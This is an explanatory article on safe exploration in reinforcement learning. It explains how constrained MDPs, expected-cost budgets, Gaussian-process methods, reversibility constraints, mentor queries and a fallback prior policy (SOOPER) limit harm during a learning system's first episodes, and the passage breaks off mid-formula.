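# Keeping a learning system safe during its first few attempts at a new task

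## What does it mean to be safe during the first attempts?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without unacceptable harm along the way. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Such a system has to take some actions before it has any evidence of what they do. The problem is hardest at the start of a new task, when the system has almost no data about what is dangerous and its mistakes can already do harm. It arises for robots, industrial controllers and language agents, which are language models that act through tools such as files, databases or email. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, included safe exploration and noted that common exploration methods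 either act at random or assume the best about untried actions, without trying to avoid dangerous ones.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simple test, a simulated room called SafeDarkRoom. In one version the room is a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles and a goal. The system perceives only its own position. It receives a reward for reaching the goal and a cost of 1 each time it steps on an obstacle, and that cost is the only sign that an obstacle is there. A companion test puts a simulated robot in a similar room. The robot senses its own speed, position and rotation but has no lidar, so it too finds obstacles by running into them. In both tests the system gets several attempts in the same room, called episodes, each of which ends when the system finishes or is reset. It starts the first episode without knowing where any of the obstacles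 are, though they cover nearly a third of the grid. By the tenth, it may know a path that avoids them.

### Three demands

The weakest safety requirement is that the final policy, the rule the system uses to choose its actions once it has finished learning, be safe. This is enough if all the learning happens in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. Much of the standard work on safe learning requires only this. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the usual algorithms for learning under safety constraints generally do not guarantee that the constraints hold throughout learning.

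A stronger demand is safety on average over the whole of learning, but this allows overcautious episodes to cancel out unsafe ones. Suppose the most harm anyone will accept in an episode is 25 units, and the system alternates between a policy that causes 50 on average and one that causes none. The long-run average is exactly 25, so the overshoots and undershoots sum to zero, yet every second episode is unsafe. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) drew attention to these "error cancellations", and Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, showed that they happen in practice. A popular family of algorithms, called primal-dual, penalizes harm, raising the penalty when there is too much harm and lowering it when there is little. The policy can then swing back and forth across the limit. In the simulations by Müller and colleagues,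 the unmodified algorithm kept breaking the constraint for as long as it ran, even as its average error shrank. They give the example of a vehicle that hits a wall, where driving overcautiously in the next episode does not repair the damage.

Safety at every attempt is the requirement that matters for a system that makes its first attempts in the real world. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where even a few severe breaches of a threshold may do irreversible harm.

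### The formal model

Most research states these demands in terms of a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give it in a standard form. At each step the system is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The task's transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ determine how likely each next state is. The step yields a reward $r$ and a cost $c \ge 0$, a number that records harm or rule-breaking. Summed over an episode, these give a total reward $R$ and a total cost $C$. Both vary from one episode to the next, because the starting state, the transitions and often the policy itself involve chance. Write $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi)$ for their expected values under a policy $\pi$. The problem is then

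$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the budget, the most cost that may build up in an episode. In SafeDarkRoom, $C$ is the number of times the system steps on an obstacle, and a budget of 3 permits three such steps per episode in expectation. Some papers replace the cost with a quantity that must stay above a threshold, which flips the inequality and changes nothing else.

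*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out that keeping reward and cost separate stops a system from achieving high performance through harmful behaviour. If designers instead fold harm into a single score as a penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of harm.

A policy is feasible on a task if its expected cost there is within the budget. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) also defines a graded version: a policy is $\xi$-feasible if its expected cost is at least $\xi$ below the budget, or $J_C(\pi) \le d - \xi$ in the notation above, where $\xi$ is the safety margin. With a budget of 25, a policy whose expected cost is estimated at 20 has a margin of 5, so it is still feasible if the true expected cost is up to 5 higher. Feasibility depends on the task as well as the policy,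 so a feasible policy may become infeasible if the obstacles move.

Safe exploration means that every policy the system uses in its successive episodes, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_K$, must be feasible, including $\pi_1$. No similar requirement applies to reward. According to Wendl and colleagues, poor performance is tolerable during learning, but a lapse in safety is not.

Several well-known guarantees do not ensure safety during the first attempts. One approach is to add up only the overshoots, so that safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones. Müller and colleagues proved that with their algorithm this total grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$, roughly as $K^{0.93}$, so the share of episodes that break the constraint by more than any fixed amount shrinks towards zero. The bound on this share shrinks slowly (constants aside, to about 0.4 times its starting value after a million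 episodes), although the algorithm did better in simulations. Zuo and colleagues reduced the total to a nearly constant amount, however long learning lasts, by tightening the constraint by a margin that starts large and narrows as data arrive.

Neither result establishes when the violations occur, but they probably occur early. The algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, for example, needs no known safe policy and begins by picking every action with equal probability. A fixed limit on total harm is small when spread over a million episodes, but over ten episodes it may be no lower than the most harm the system could do. Methods that guarantee feasibility from the first episode have to assume more. The method in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), for instance, requires a policy already known to be safe with a margin.

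### What an expected-cost limit allows in a single attempt

Even safe exploration, as defined above, limits only expected cost, which is a poor predictor of the cost of any one episode. A policy that causes no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 5% has an expected cost of 5. It is therefore feasible under a budget of 5, even though 5% of its episodes cost 20 times the budget. A system could use this policy from its first episode and meet the formal definition of safe exploration throughout.

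Three measures together describe safety more fully than any one of them alone. The mean cost is the average of $C$ over episodes. The violation rate is the share of episodes in which $C$ exceeds the budget $d$. The excess cost is the average of $\max(0, C-d)$, the amount by which an episode exceeds the budget, with episodes within the budget counted as zero. The policies below all have the same mean cost, which just meets a budget of 5.

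| Policy | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 5 in every episode | 5 | 0% | 0 |
| Cost 100 in 5% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5% | 4.75 |
| Cost 6 in five episodes out of six, otherwise 0 | 5 | 83% | 0.83 |

An expected-cost limit restricts how often very high costs can occur. Because costs are never negative, a policy with mean cost at most $d$ can reach a cost of $20d$ in no more than one episode in twenty (Markov's inequality), and the policy in the second row is exactly at that bound. But the limit does not usefully bound the violation rate, as the third row shows. A low violation rate does not imply a low excess cost either. The total of overshoots that Zuo and colleagues bound differs from excess cost because it compares each policy's expected cost with the limit, so the policy in the second row would add nothing to it.

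A policy with a low expected cost can still have very costly episodes, even after training has finished. Tetteh and Fleming ran trained policies for 100 episodes each on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, and measured both the mean cost and the average cost of the worst ten episodes. On one task, a standard method called constrained policy optimisation had a mean cost of 19, but its worst ten episodes averaged 139. Making the constraints stricter mostly destroyed the reward without bringing the worst episodes within budget. Heavy tails are not inevitable, since on simulated running and walking tasks one method kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget in every training run on three tasks out of four. The samples are small (ten bad episodes per run, usually three runs), but a sevenfold gap between the mean and the tail is hard to attribute to noise.

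*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a constraint stricter than a limit on expected damage: the total damage in an episode must stay within the limit with probability 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the difference with a toy problem. Each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends both. Under the probability-one rule with a limit of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always 5. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies average 5 units of reward, so the stricter constraint does not reduce the average reward here. The second policy also averages 5 units of damage, but about a third of its episodes do more than that.

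Another option is to limit the probability that anything bad, such as a collision, happens in an episode. Mestres and colleagues point out that this differs from limiting expected cost, though the right choice of cost can make one limit imply the other. If each step in collision costs 1, the chance of at least one collision cannot exceed the expected number of colliding steps, so an expected-cost limit of 0.01 keeps the chance of collision to 1% or less. But keeping the chance of collision to 1% does not keep the expected cost to 0.01. A robot that collides in 1% of episodes and then stays stuck against the obstacle for 50 steps has an expected cost of 0.5.

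A constraint can also apply to each step separately. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that meeting a budget in expectation does not make every action safe, and for some hazards safety depends on each action. For others, a per-step rule is too strict. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which can safely use a lot of energy for a short time as long as its battery does not run out. The choice depends on whether the harm accumulates, and it affects what published results mean. Kitamura and colleagues prove zero violation in every episode, but their constraint limits an expected value, so individual episodes may still exceed the limit.

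### Learning from other tasks

Much of the work on early safety uses meta-learning, which means training a system on many related tasks so that it needs little data to learn a new one. Ni and Kamgarpour describe two phases of meta-learning for tasks with constraints. The training phase usually takes place in a simulator, where constraint violations do no damage. There the system can practise on as many tasks as the designers generate, and it can query any state and action to see what would follow. The tasks might differ in the friction of a surface or the stiffness of a robot's joints. In the testing phase, the system faces one new task in the real world without knowing its details. It can only run a policy and observe what happens, and violations can now do damage. Researchers usually assume that the new task comes from the same distribution, or population, of tasks as the training ones.

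An average over tasks can also be misleading. Some methods train a policy to satisfy the constraint on average over the task distribution, while others require it to do so on every task. A policy that satisfies the constraint on average across a thousand simulated rooms may still violate it in a hundred of them, so the average is a poor guide to whether a robot will be safe in one particular room.

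Once the new task begins, the system can adapt in two ways. One is to update its parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the best-known scheme, model-agnostic meta-learning, as two nested loops. The inner loop simulates adapting to a single training task. The outer loop adjusts the starting parameters so that this adaptation works better across all the training tasks. The resulting parameters need only a few gradient updates, small corrections computed from fresh data, to suit a new task.

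The other way leaves the parameters unchanged. The policy takes as input the current state and a record of states, actions, rewards and costs from earlier episodes and the current one. Its behaviour changes because the record grows. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the leading hypothesis about such systems, that training has built something like a learning algorithm into the network's ordinary computation. This approach can be more practical because, as Moeini and colleagues note, a system in use may lack the means to compute gradients, and further training can erase behaviour learned earlier.

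The two routes also differ in how soon they can adapt. A method that updates parameters typically collects at least one whole episode before it changes anything, so it relies entirely on earlier training during the first episode. A policy that reads its history has the position of the first obstacle in its input one step after hitting it, and could avoid that square for the rest of the episode if training has taught it to use the information. At the first step, neither has any data from the new room, so any caution has to come from earlier training or from the people who built the system.

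## Can a system learn what is dangerous without knowing anything beforehand?

A better learning algorithm cannot supply the caution a system needs before it has any data. Suppose a system faces a machine with two buttons. It knows that the green button is harmless and earns 1 point per press, but nobody has tried the grey one. In task A the grey button earns 10 points per press, and in task B it destroys the machine. As long as the system presses only green, it observes the same things in both tasks, so it must behave the same way in both.

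Let $p$ be the probability that the system ever presses the grey button. Pressing the green button gives no information about the grey one, even after a million presses, so $p$ is the same in both tasks. The system destroys the machine with probability $p$ in task B and misses the better button forever with probability $1-p$ in task A. These probabilities sum to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. Randomizing only shifts the risk of failure from one task to the other.

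A harsher version, the "Heaven or Hell" problem, comes from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The system doesn't know whether either action is safe, so even its first move could leave it with low reward permanently.

The argument applies fully only when a single trial does more harm than anyone will accept. In SafeDarkRoom, a system with a budget of 3 can find a few obstacles by hitting them. With a budget of zero it cannot, and the deadlock returns. Even then, a system that knows one harmless action can stay safe by repeating it forever, but improving while staying safe is difficult.

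Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the system can recover from any mistake, either because someone resets it periodically or because there is always a way back. Its usual measure is regret, the total reward a system loses compared with a reference policy, and an algorithm succeeds if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Low regret does not imply safety. For a simple control problem with one state variable, *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) proves that regret can grow as slowly as one likes with no limit on how bad the worst moment gets. The controller whose worst moment is least bad has regret that grows in proportion to time.

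### Systems that must find the best policy

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a stronger result about systems that get no resets. They consider every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. A system is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, its expected future reward converges to the best achievable from its current position:

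$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

where $\nu$ is the environment, $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and values run from 0 to 1. The words "from its current position" make this a fairly weak demand. A system stuck in a trap meets it, because the best policy inside the trap does no better.

The theorem also assumes No Heaven, meaning that in the true environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Suppose the system tries some sequence of actions only seven times in a situation that keeps recurring. Another computable environment could match the true one exactly until the eighth try and then give maximal reward forever. This environment fits everything the system has seen, and a system that never makes the eighth try falls short of the optimum there, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after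 any number of tries, so an asymptotically optimal system must try every sequence of actions infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring.

If one of those sequences has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the system, the probability of surviving $n$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, fewer than 1% of systems survive 500 tries. Formally, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that recognizable opportunities to cause it with any fixed probability eventually stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call a system incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible, because a capable system in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for systems that are optimal only on average over time.

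The theorem concerns the limit of an endless run, so it gives no timeline and implies nothing about the first ten attempts. "Incapacitated" is also not always the right word, since a chess program is unable to destroy itself but that inability does it no harm.

It also does not cover systems that start with a probability for each possible environment and maximize expected reward, because these may stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either never gives a reward, which has a prior probability of one half, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. At first, trying the second action once is worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.5875 against 0.5. But after a failed try at step 100, the probability that the action never gives a reward is 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The system stops trying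 the action, so it misses the rewards if they start at step 200.

The system in this example is not subject to the theorem because its prior makes some environments too unlikely to be worth testing. Every way to resolve the deadlock similarly rules out some possibilities before the system has the data to do so.

### A safe starting point and a limit on change

One way out is to assume that similar actions have similar effects. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm called SafeOpt on this idea. One of their applications was choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice can cause pain. Each trial tests one setting $x$ and returns a noisy measurement of a value $f(x)$, which must never fall below a threshold $h$. The designer supplies at least one setting known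 to be safe and a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance. Without noise, a measurement at $x'$ certifies every setting $x$ for which

$$f(x') - L\,d(x',x) \ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the settings.

Suppose the safety value is 1.0 at $x=0$, must not fall below 0, and changes by at most 2 per unit of $x$. At $x=0.5$ the lowest possible value is $1.0 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$, so every setting from 0 to 0.5 is certified safe, though the system has tested only $x=0$. It next tests $x=0.5$ and measures 0.6. The value cannot fall below 0 within $0.6/2 = 0.3$ of that point, so the certified region now extends to 0.8. The extensions get shorter as the safety value approaches 0, so a measurement of 0.1 at $x=0.8$ would extend the region by only 0.05.

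This breaks the deadlock because a harmless trial now gives information about untried settings nearby, which pressing the green button never did. When measurements are noisy, the system uses the lowest plausible value instead of the measured one. If the measurement of 0.6 could be off by 0.1, the certified region ends at 0.75. SafeOpt gets the range of plausible values from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions that it updates after each trial. SafeOpt then tests the setting whose value is most uncertain among those that might be the best or might enlarge the certified region.

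Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, every setting tested is safe, including the first, and that the algorithm comes close to the best reachable setting after a bounded number of trials. The best reachable setting may be far from the best overall. If the safety value in the example dips below 0 between 0.9 and 1.2 and the best setting is at 2, no sequence of certified steps can cross the gap. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids this problem by requiring an initial set of safe settings large enough to determine the constraint elsewhere.

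SafeOpt maximizes the same value that it must keep safe. Later variants separate the two. The one in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) still needs an initial safe setting and a limit on how fast the functions change.

### Keeping a way back

SafeOpt applies when one trial does not affect the next. But driving a rover into a crater changes what it can do next. For such cases, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. Exploration algorithms commonly assume that an environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Few physical systems satisfy this assumption, because mistakes such as crashing a helicopter can be irreversible.

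Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restrict the system to policies that keep a way back to its starting state. A policy is $\delta$-safe if, when someone recalls the system at a random time, a return policy exists that brings it back with probability at least $\delta$. A single return policy has to work across the environments to which the system assigns some probability. If the way back is either left or right, with equal probability, and a wrong turn is fatal, the system should not set out, even though a way back certainly exists.

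Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so the algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check. In one experiment, a simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. An ordinary exploration method soon got stuck in one. With a 98% probability of return, the safe version removed more than twice as much uncertainty about the terrain as the ordinary method. With a 70% probability, it removed about eleven times as much. Guaranteeing return was impossible. These are single simulated runs, but they show that getting stuck can limit learning more than caution does.

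The rover needed prior knowledge too, namely a coarse height map from orbit and a model of which slopes it could climb. Being able to go back also does not limit harm that a system can recover from. In SafeDarkRoom, a system can walk away from every obstacle it hits and still exceed its limit on collisions. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the two ideas, so a rover enters only places that it can certify as safe and can also leave. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) extends the combination to systems with continuous motion.

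Knowledge of the family of tasks can also let a system avoid a dangerous action without trying it first. If a warning light is on in every task where the grey button is fatal, a system that knows this can avoid the button whenever the light is on.

### Asking someone who knows

A system can also learn about an action without taking it, by asking for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models a system that sees a new situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, but the system never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the system's.

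The system needs both a mentor and a way to know when to ask for help. The paper assumes local generalization, meaning that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the situations. This assumption resembles SafeOpt's limit on change.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose share of steps spent asking shrinks to zero has a worst-case regret that tends to 1. In the worst case, the system almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and lets the correct action vary independently between them, so asking in one section teaches the system nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and $L=1$, and the system asks 1,000 questions over a million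 steps. At least 90% of sections get no question, and there the system is wrong about half the time. Each error has only a 0.000025 chance of causing catastrophe on average, but some 450,000 errors reduce the chance of avoiding it to about 1 in 77,000.

The way out is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too complex. The algorithm then keeps a weighted vote over the candidate policies and asks at random now and then to update the weights. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from any in which it has seen the mentor take the proposed action. The vote keeps errors rare, and the distance check keeps each error small. For $T$ steps and situations described by $n$ numbers, the bounds are

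$$\text{regret} = O\!\left(\tfrac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\right), \qquad \text{questions} = O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\left(\tfrac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\right)\right).$$

Here $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class, $D$ is the largest distance between situations, and $\sigma$ is smaller when an adversary can concentrate the situations more heavily on hard cases.

The follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues adds the goal of high reward, in environments with irreversible actions and no resets. Regret now compares the total reward of the mentor and the system when they start from the same state and act independently, so it includes all the reward lost by falling into a trap. The proof relies on the algorithm never observing the probabilities of catastrophe. Its safety guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that fits the assumptions,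 and a system that is safe under all of them must end up in states much like the mentor's. Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$.

These bounds weaken quickly as situations become more complex. The table gives their values after a million steps, with all constants and logarithms left out, so it shows the trend but doesn't predict actual results.

| Numbers describing a situation ($n$) | Avoiding catastrophe: regret | Avoiding catastrophe: steps spent asking | High reward: average regret per step | High reward: steps spent asking |
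|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% | 0.18 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | 0.53 | 53% |

The guarantee is almost meaningless when ten numbers describe each situation, and a camera image contains many thousands. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that an initial data set could greatly reduce how often the system needs to ask questions. But the method is most cautious at the start. Every situation is unfamiliar then, so the system always asks the mentor at the first step, and its early safety depends on the mentor.

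Cohen and colleagues propose another rule for when to ask for help. Their system, Mentee, hands control to a mentor with a probability that rises with the expected information gain from doing so. This probability falls to zero over time, and Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where each square held a permanent trap with probability 0.2. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor while deferring on about 7% of steps, whereas three asymptotically optimal systems explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but it can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly predicts that a square is safe.

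A system without a mentor may still be able to decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) proves that a system with this option can make its average regret shrink towards zero when situations come from a fixed distribution, though this bound also worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions. Language agents that stop when unsure use the same option.

### When an assumption is false

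A wrong limit on change can cause harm at the first new trial. In the SafeOpt example, suppose the safety value can really change by 4 per unit instead of 2. At $x=0.5$, which the system has certified, the value could be $1.0 - 4 \times 0.5 = -1$. The system may discover the error only when a measurement causes an accident. A more cautious limit of 10 shrinks the first certified region to only 0.1, which slows exploration. In simulations, *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) found that setting the limit either too high or too low made a SafeOpt-like method explore less well.

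Designers rarely know the true limit. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) modified SafeOpt to work without one, certifying a setting as safe when the Gaussian process's lower bound for it is high enough. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that several popular variants do the same. The designer must still assume how smooth the function is when setting up the Gaussian process, and if that assumption is wrong, the lower bounds may be wrong too. An error about the starting setting is worse, because if that setting is unsafe, the first trial does the harm.

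A system that relies on reversibility needs a model of what it can undo. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover is only as safe as its beliefs about slopes are accurate. When it used the average of those beliefs instead of the full range, it performed as badly as the unsafe explorer, even with a required return probability of 98%. Algorithms that assume a fully reversible world make no allowance for traps. The ability to return also concerns only the system's own state, so a delivery robot that knocks someone over can still drive back to its depot. Knowledge of a task family fails in a similar way when the new task lies outside the family, because the warning light may be off even when the button is fatal.

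A mentor must be safe, and must be available before the system acts. Regret is measured relative to the mentor, so if the mentor causes a catastrophe in 5% of runs, a system with zero regret does too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no reliably safe mentor. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complex and unfamiliar, without being able to recognize them as dangerous. Such a mentor can safely demonstrate what to do but cannot be relied on to veto a bad proposal.

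The distance check can fail without warning, because the system does not ask for help when a dangerous situation looks like a familiar one. In an example from Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, the cancer risk from a spot on an X-ray jumps at 3 mm, but a system that compares only sizes will treat a 3.1 mm spot like a 3 mm one. Their proof assumes that the system measures such distances perfectly, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. Declining to act depends on the same judgement of familiarity. It also requires doing nothing to be safe, which it is not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

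## How does a cautious starting policy protect the first episodes?

A prior policy is a cautious policy that exists before the new task starts and can take control at any time. For a car in the fast lane, which cannot safely do nothing, it could be a policy that reliably slows down and pulls over. A prior policy may be slow and earn little reward, but it is meant to keep the cost within the budget while the system gathers data for a better policy.

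A system learns little if it falls back to the prior policy too early, but if it waits too long, it may already be in a state where that policy cannot avoid harm. Wendl and colleagues address this timing problem with SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), an algorithm from January 2026. Before every action, SOOPER estimates how much harm would result from falling back in the worst plausible case.

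### The worst plausible cost of falling back

SOOPER learns a model of the task's dynamics, that is, of how each action changes the state. After $n$ episodes, the model gives a best prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ of the next state and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. Any dynamics $\tilde f$ close enough to the prediction counts as plausible:

$$\mathcal{F}_n = \{\tilde f : |\tilde f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s,a\},$$

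where $\beta_n$ sets how wide the error bars are. For a race car, one plausible model might have the car skid in a fast turn while another has it hold the road. The theory also keeps out any model that an earlier episode has excluded, so the set can only shrink.

The algorithm then needs the highest expected cost that the prior policy could run up under any plausible model. Searching through all the models for the worst one is intractable. SOOPER instead simulates the prior policy under the best prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

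$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big].$$

The simulation starts with state $s$ and action $a$, and the prior policy chooses every later action. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later costs count for less, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of pessimism. Wendl and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ is large enough, $Q_n$ is at least as high as the true worst case.

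Before each action, the system adds this pessimistic remainder to the cost so far, $C_{<t}$ (also discounted):

$$\Phi_t = C_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_n(s_t,a_t).$$

If $\Phi_t < d$, the system takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

### One episode with numbers

Suppose the budget is 10 and ignore the discount. A race car has accumulated a cost of 4 when its new policy proposes an action. The pessimistic estimate of the cost from that action onward is 5, for a total of 9, so the car takes the action, which adds no cost. The new policy then proposes cutting between two tyres, and the estimate for that action is 7. The total would be 11, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over.

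The car never incurs the remainder of 7, because that figure applies to the rejected action. The previous check showed that the prior policy, starting from wherever the last action led, would add at most 5 in expectation under any plausible model, so the expected total after the switch is at most 9. After each permitted action, the car can still switch to the prior policy and keep the expected total within the limit, much as Moldovan and Abbeel's rover always had a way back.

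The figure of 5 is an average over chance events. A gust or a late motor command might put the car in a worse position, from which the prior policy adds a cost of 8, and the episode would then end with a total cost of 12. SOOPER's guarantee allows this because it applies to the expected cost of an episode.

Keeping a running total also lets the system take more risk later if it has taken little so far. If the car had accumulated a cost of only 1, the move between the tyres would have had a total of 8, and the check would have allowed it. A fixed limit on the risk of each action would treat both cases alike.

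The same arithmetic works in SafeDarkRoom, the grid of hidden obstacles, where the simplest prior policy is to stand still. Suppose that standing still adds no cost, even on an obstacle. Stepping onto an unknown square and then standing still adds at most 1. If the total must stay below a budget of 3, the system may keep moving after its first collision, because a second would bring the total to only 2. After the second, another step could bring the total to 3, so the system stands still for the rest of the episode. It never hits more than two obstacles in any episode, including the first, because this calculation uses the worst outcome instead of an average. The system may stop before reaching the goal in the first episode, but it can then use the locations of those two obstacles in the second.

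### Why early episodes look like the prior policy

Suppose the prior policy's true cost is 2 over a 50-step episode, and the budget is 10. At the start the model is poor, so an uncertainty penalty of 0.2 per step adds 10 to the estimated cost. This pessimistic estimate is 12, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy runs from the first step. Once the penalty has fallen to 0.05 per step, the estimate is only 4.5, which leaves 5.5 for trying something new.

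Even an episode spent entirely on the prior policy helps make the check less strict. $Q_n$ is computed for a single new action followed by the prior policy's path, so the prior policy's episodes supply data along that path. In simulations of a race car and of a pole on a moving cart, Wendl and colleagues found that the prior policy took over less often as training went on.

Between episodes, the system trains its new policy in a simulator built from the learned model. A simulated episode ends wherever the check would have triggered the switch to the prior policy, and the new policy then receives the reward that the prior policy would earn from there under the least favourable plausible model. Suppose one route to the goal earns 5 before the switch and the prior policy would then earn 6 more, for a total of 11. Another route earns 14 without triggering the switch, so training favours that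 route. If every new route were worth less than the prior policy's own, training would favour switching to the prior policy immediately.

This turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one, in which the system only has to maximize reward. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the policy kept incurring high costs on the cart-pole and race-car tasks, because nothing in its training indicated that the prior policy would step in.

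The simulator also adds a reward bonus for visiting states where the model's predictions are uncertain. Without it, the system might stop at the best policy among those it can already show to be safe, when a better one lies just outside that set. Earlier methods often enlarged the set first, in a separate phase that explored without regard to reward. SOOPER enlarges it while also pursuing reward, but the size of the bonus matters. On the cart-pole task, a small bonus led to too little exploration, and a large one reduced reward in the short run. The bonus affects only the actions the policy proposes, and every real action still has to pass the check.

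### What the safety theorem requires

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy SOOPER runs keeps its expected cost within the budget, from the first episode to the last. Here $\delta$ bounds the probability that the true dynamics fall outside the error bars.

The proof assumes that random disturbances are Gaussian and are added to the next state. It also assumes that the dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known limits on how fast, and that the error bars are wide enough to contain the true dynamics. Most importantly, it assumes that the prior policy stays within the budget under every model that is plausible before learning begins. Since the true dynamics are assumed to be among those models, the prior policy must already be safe on the true task. The theorem therefore covers how to improve a safe policy without losing its safety, but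 not how to find that policy in the first place.

A second theorem shows that SOOPER's regret, the total reward it loses relative to the best feasible policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the dynamics are simple enough to learn from limited data. This does not guarantee good performance in the first ten episodes.

The theory also prescribes how much pessimism is enough:

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{m})\,\beta_N}{\sigma},$$

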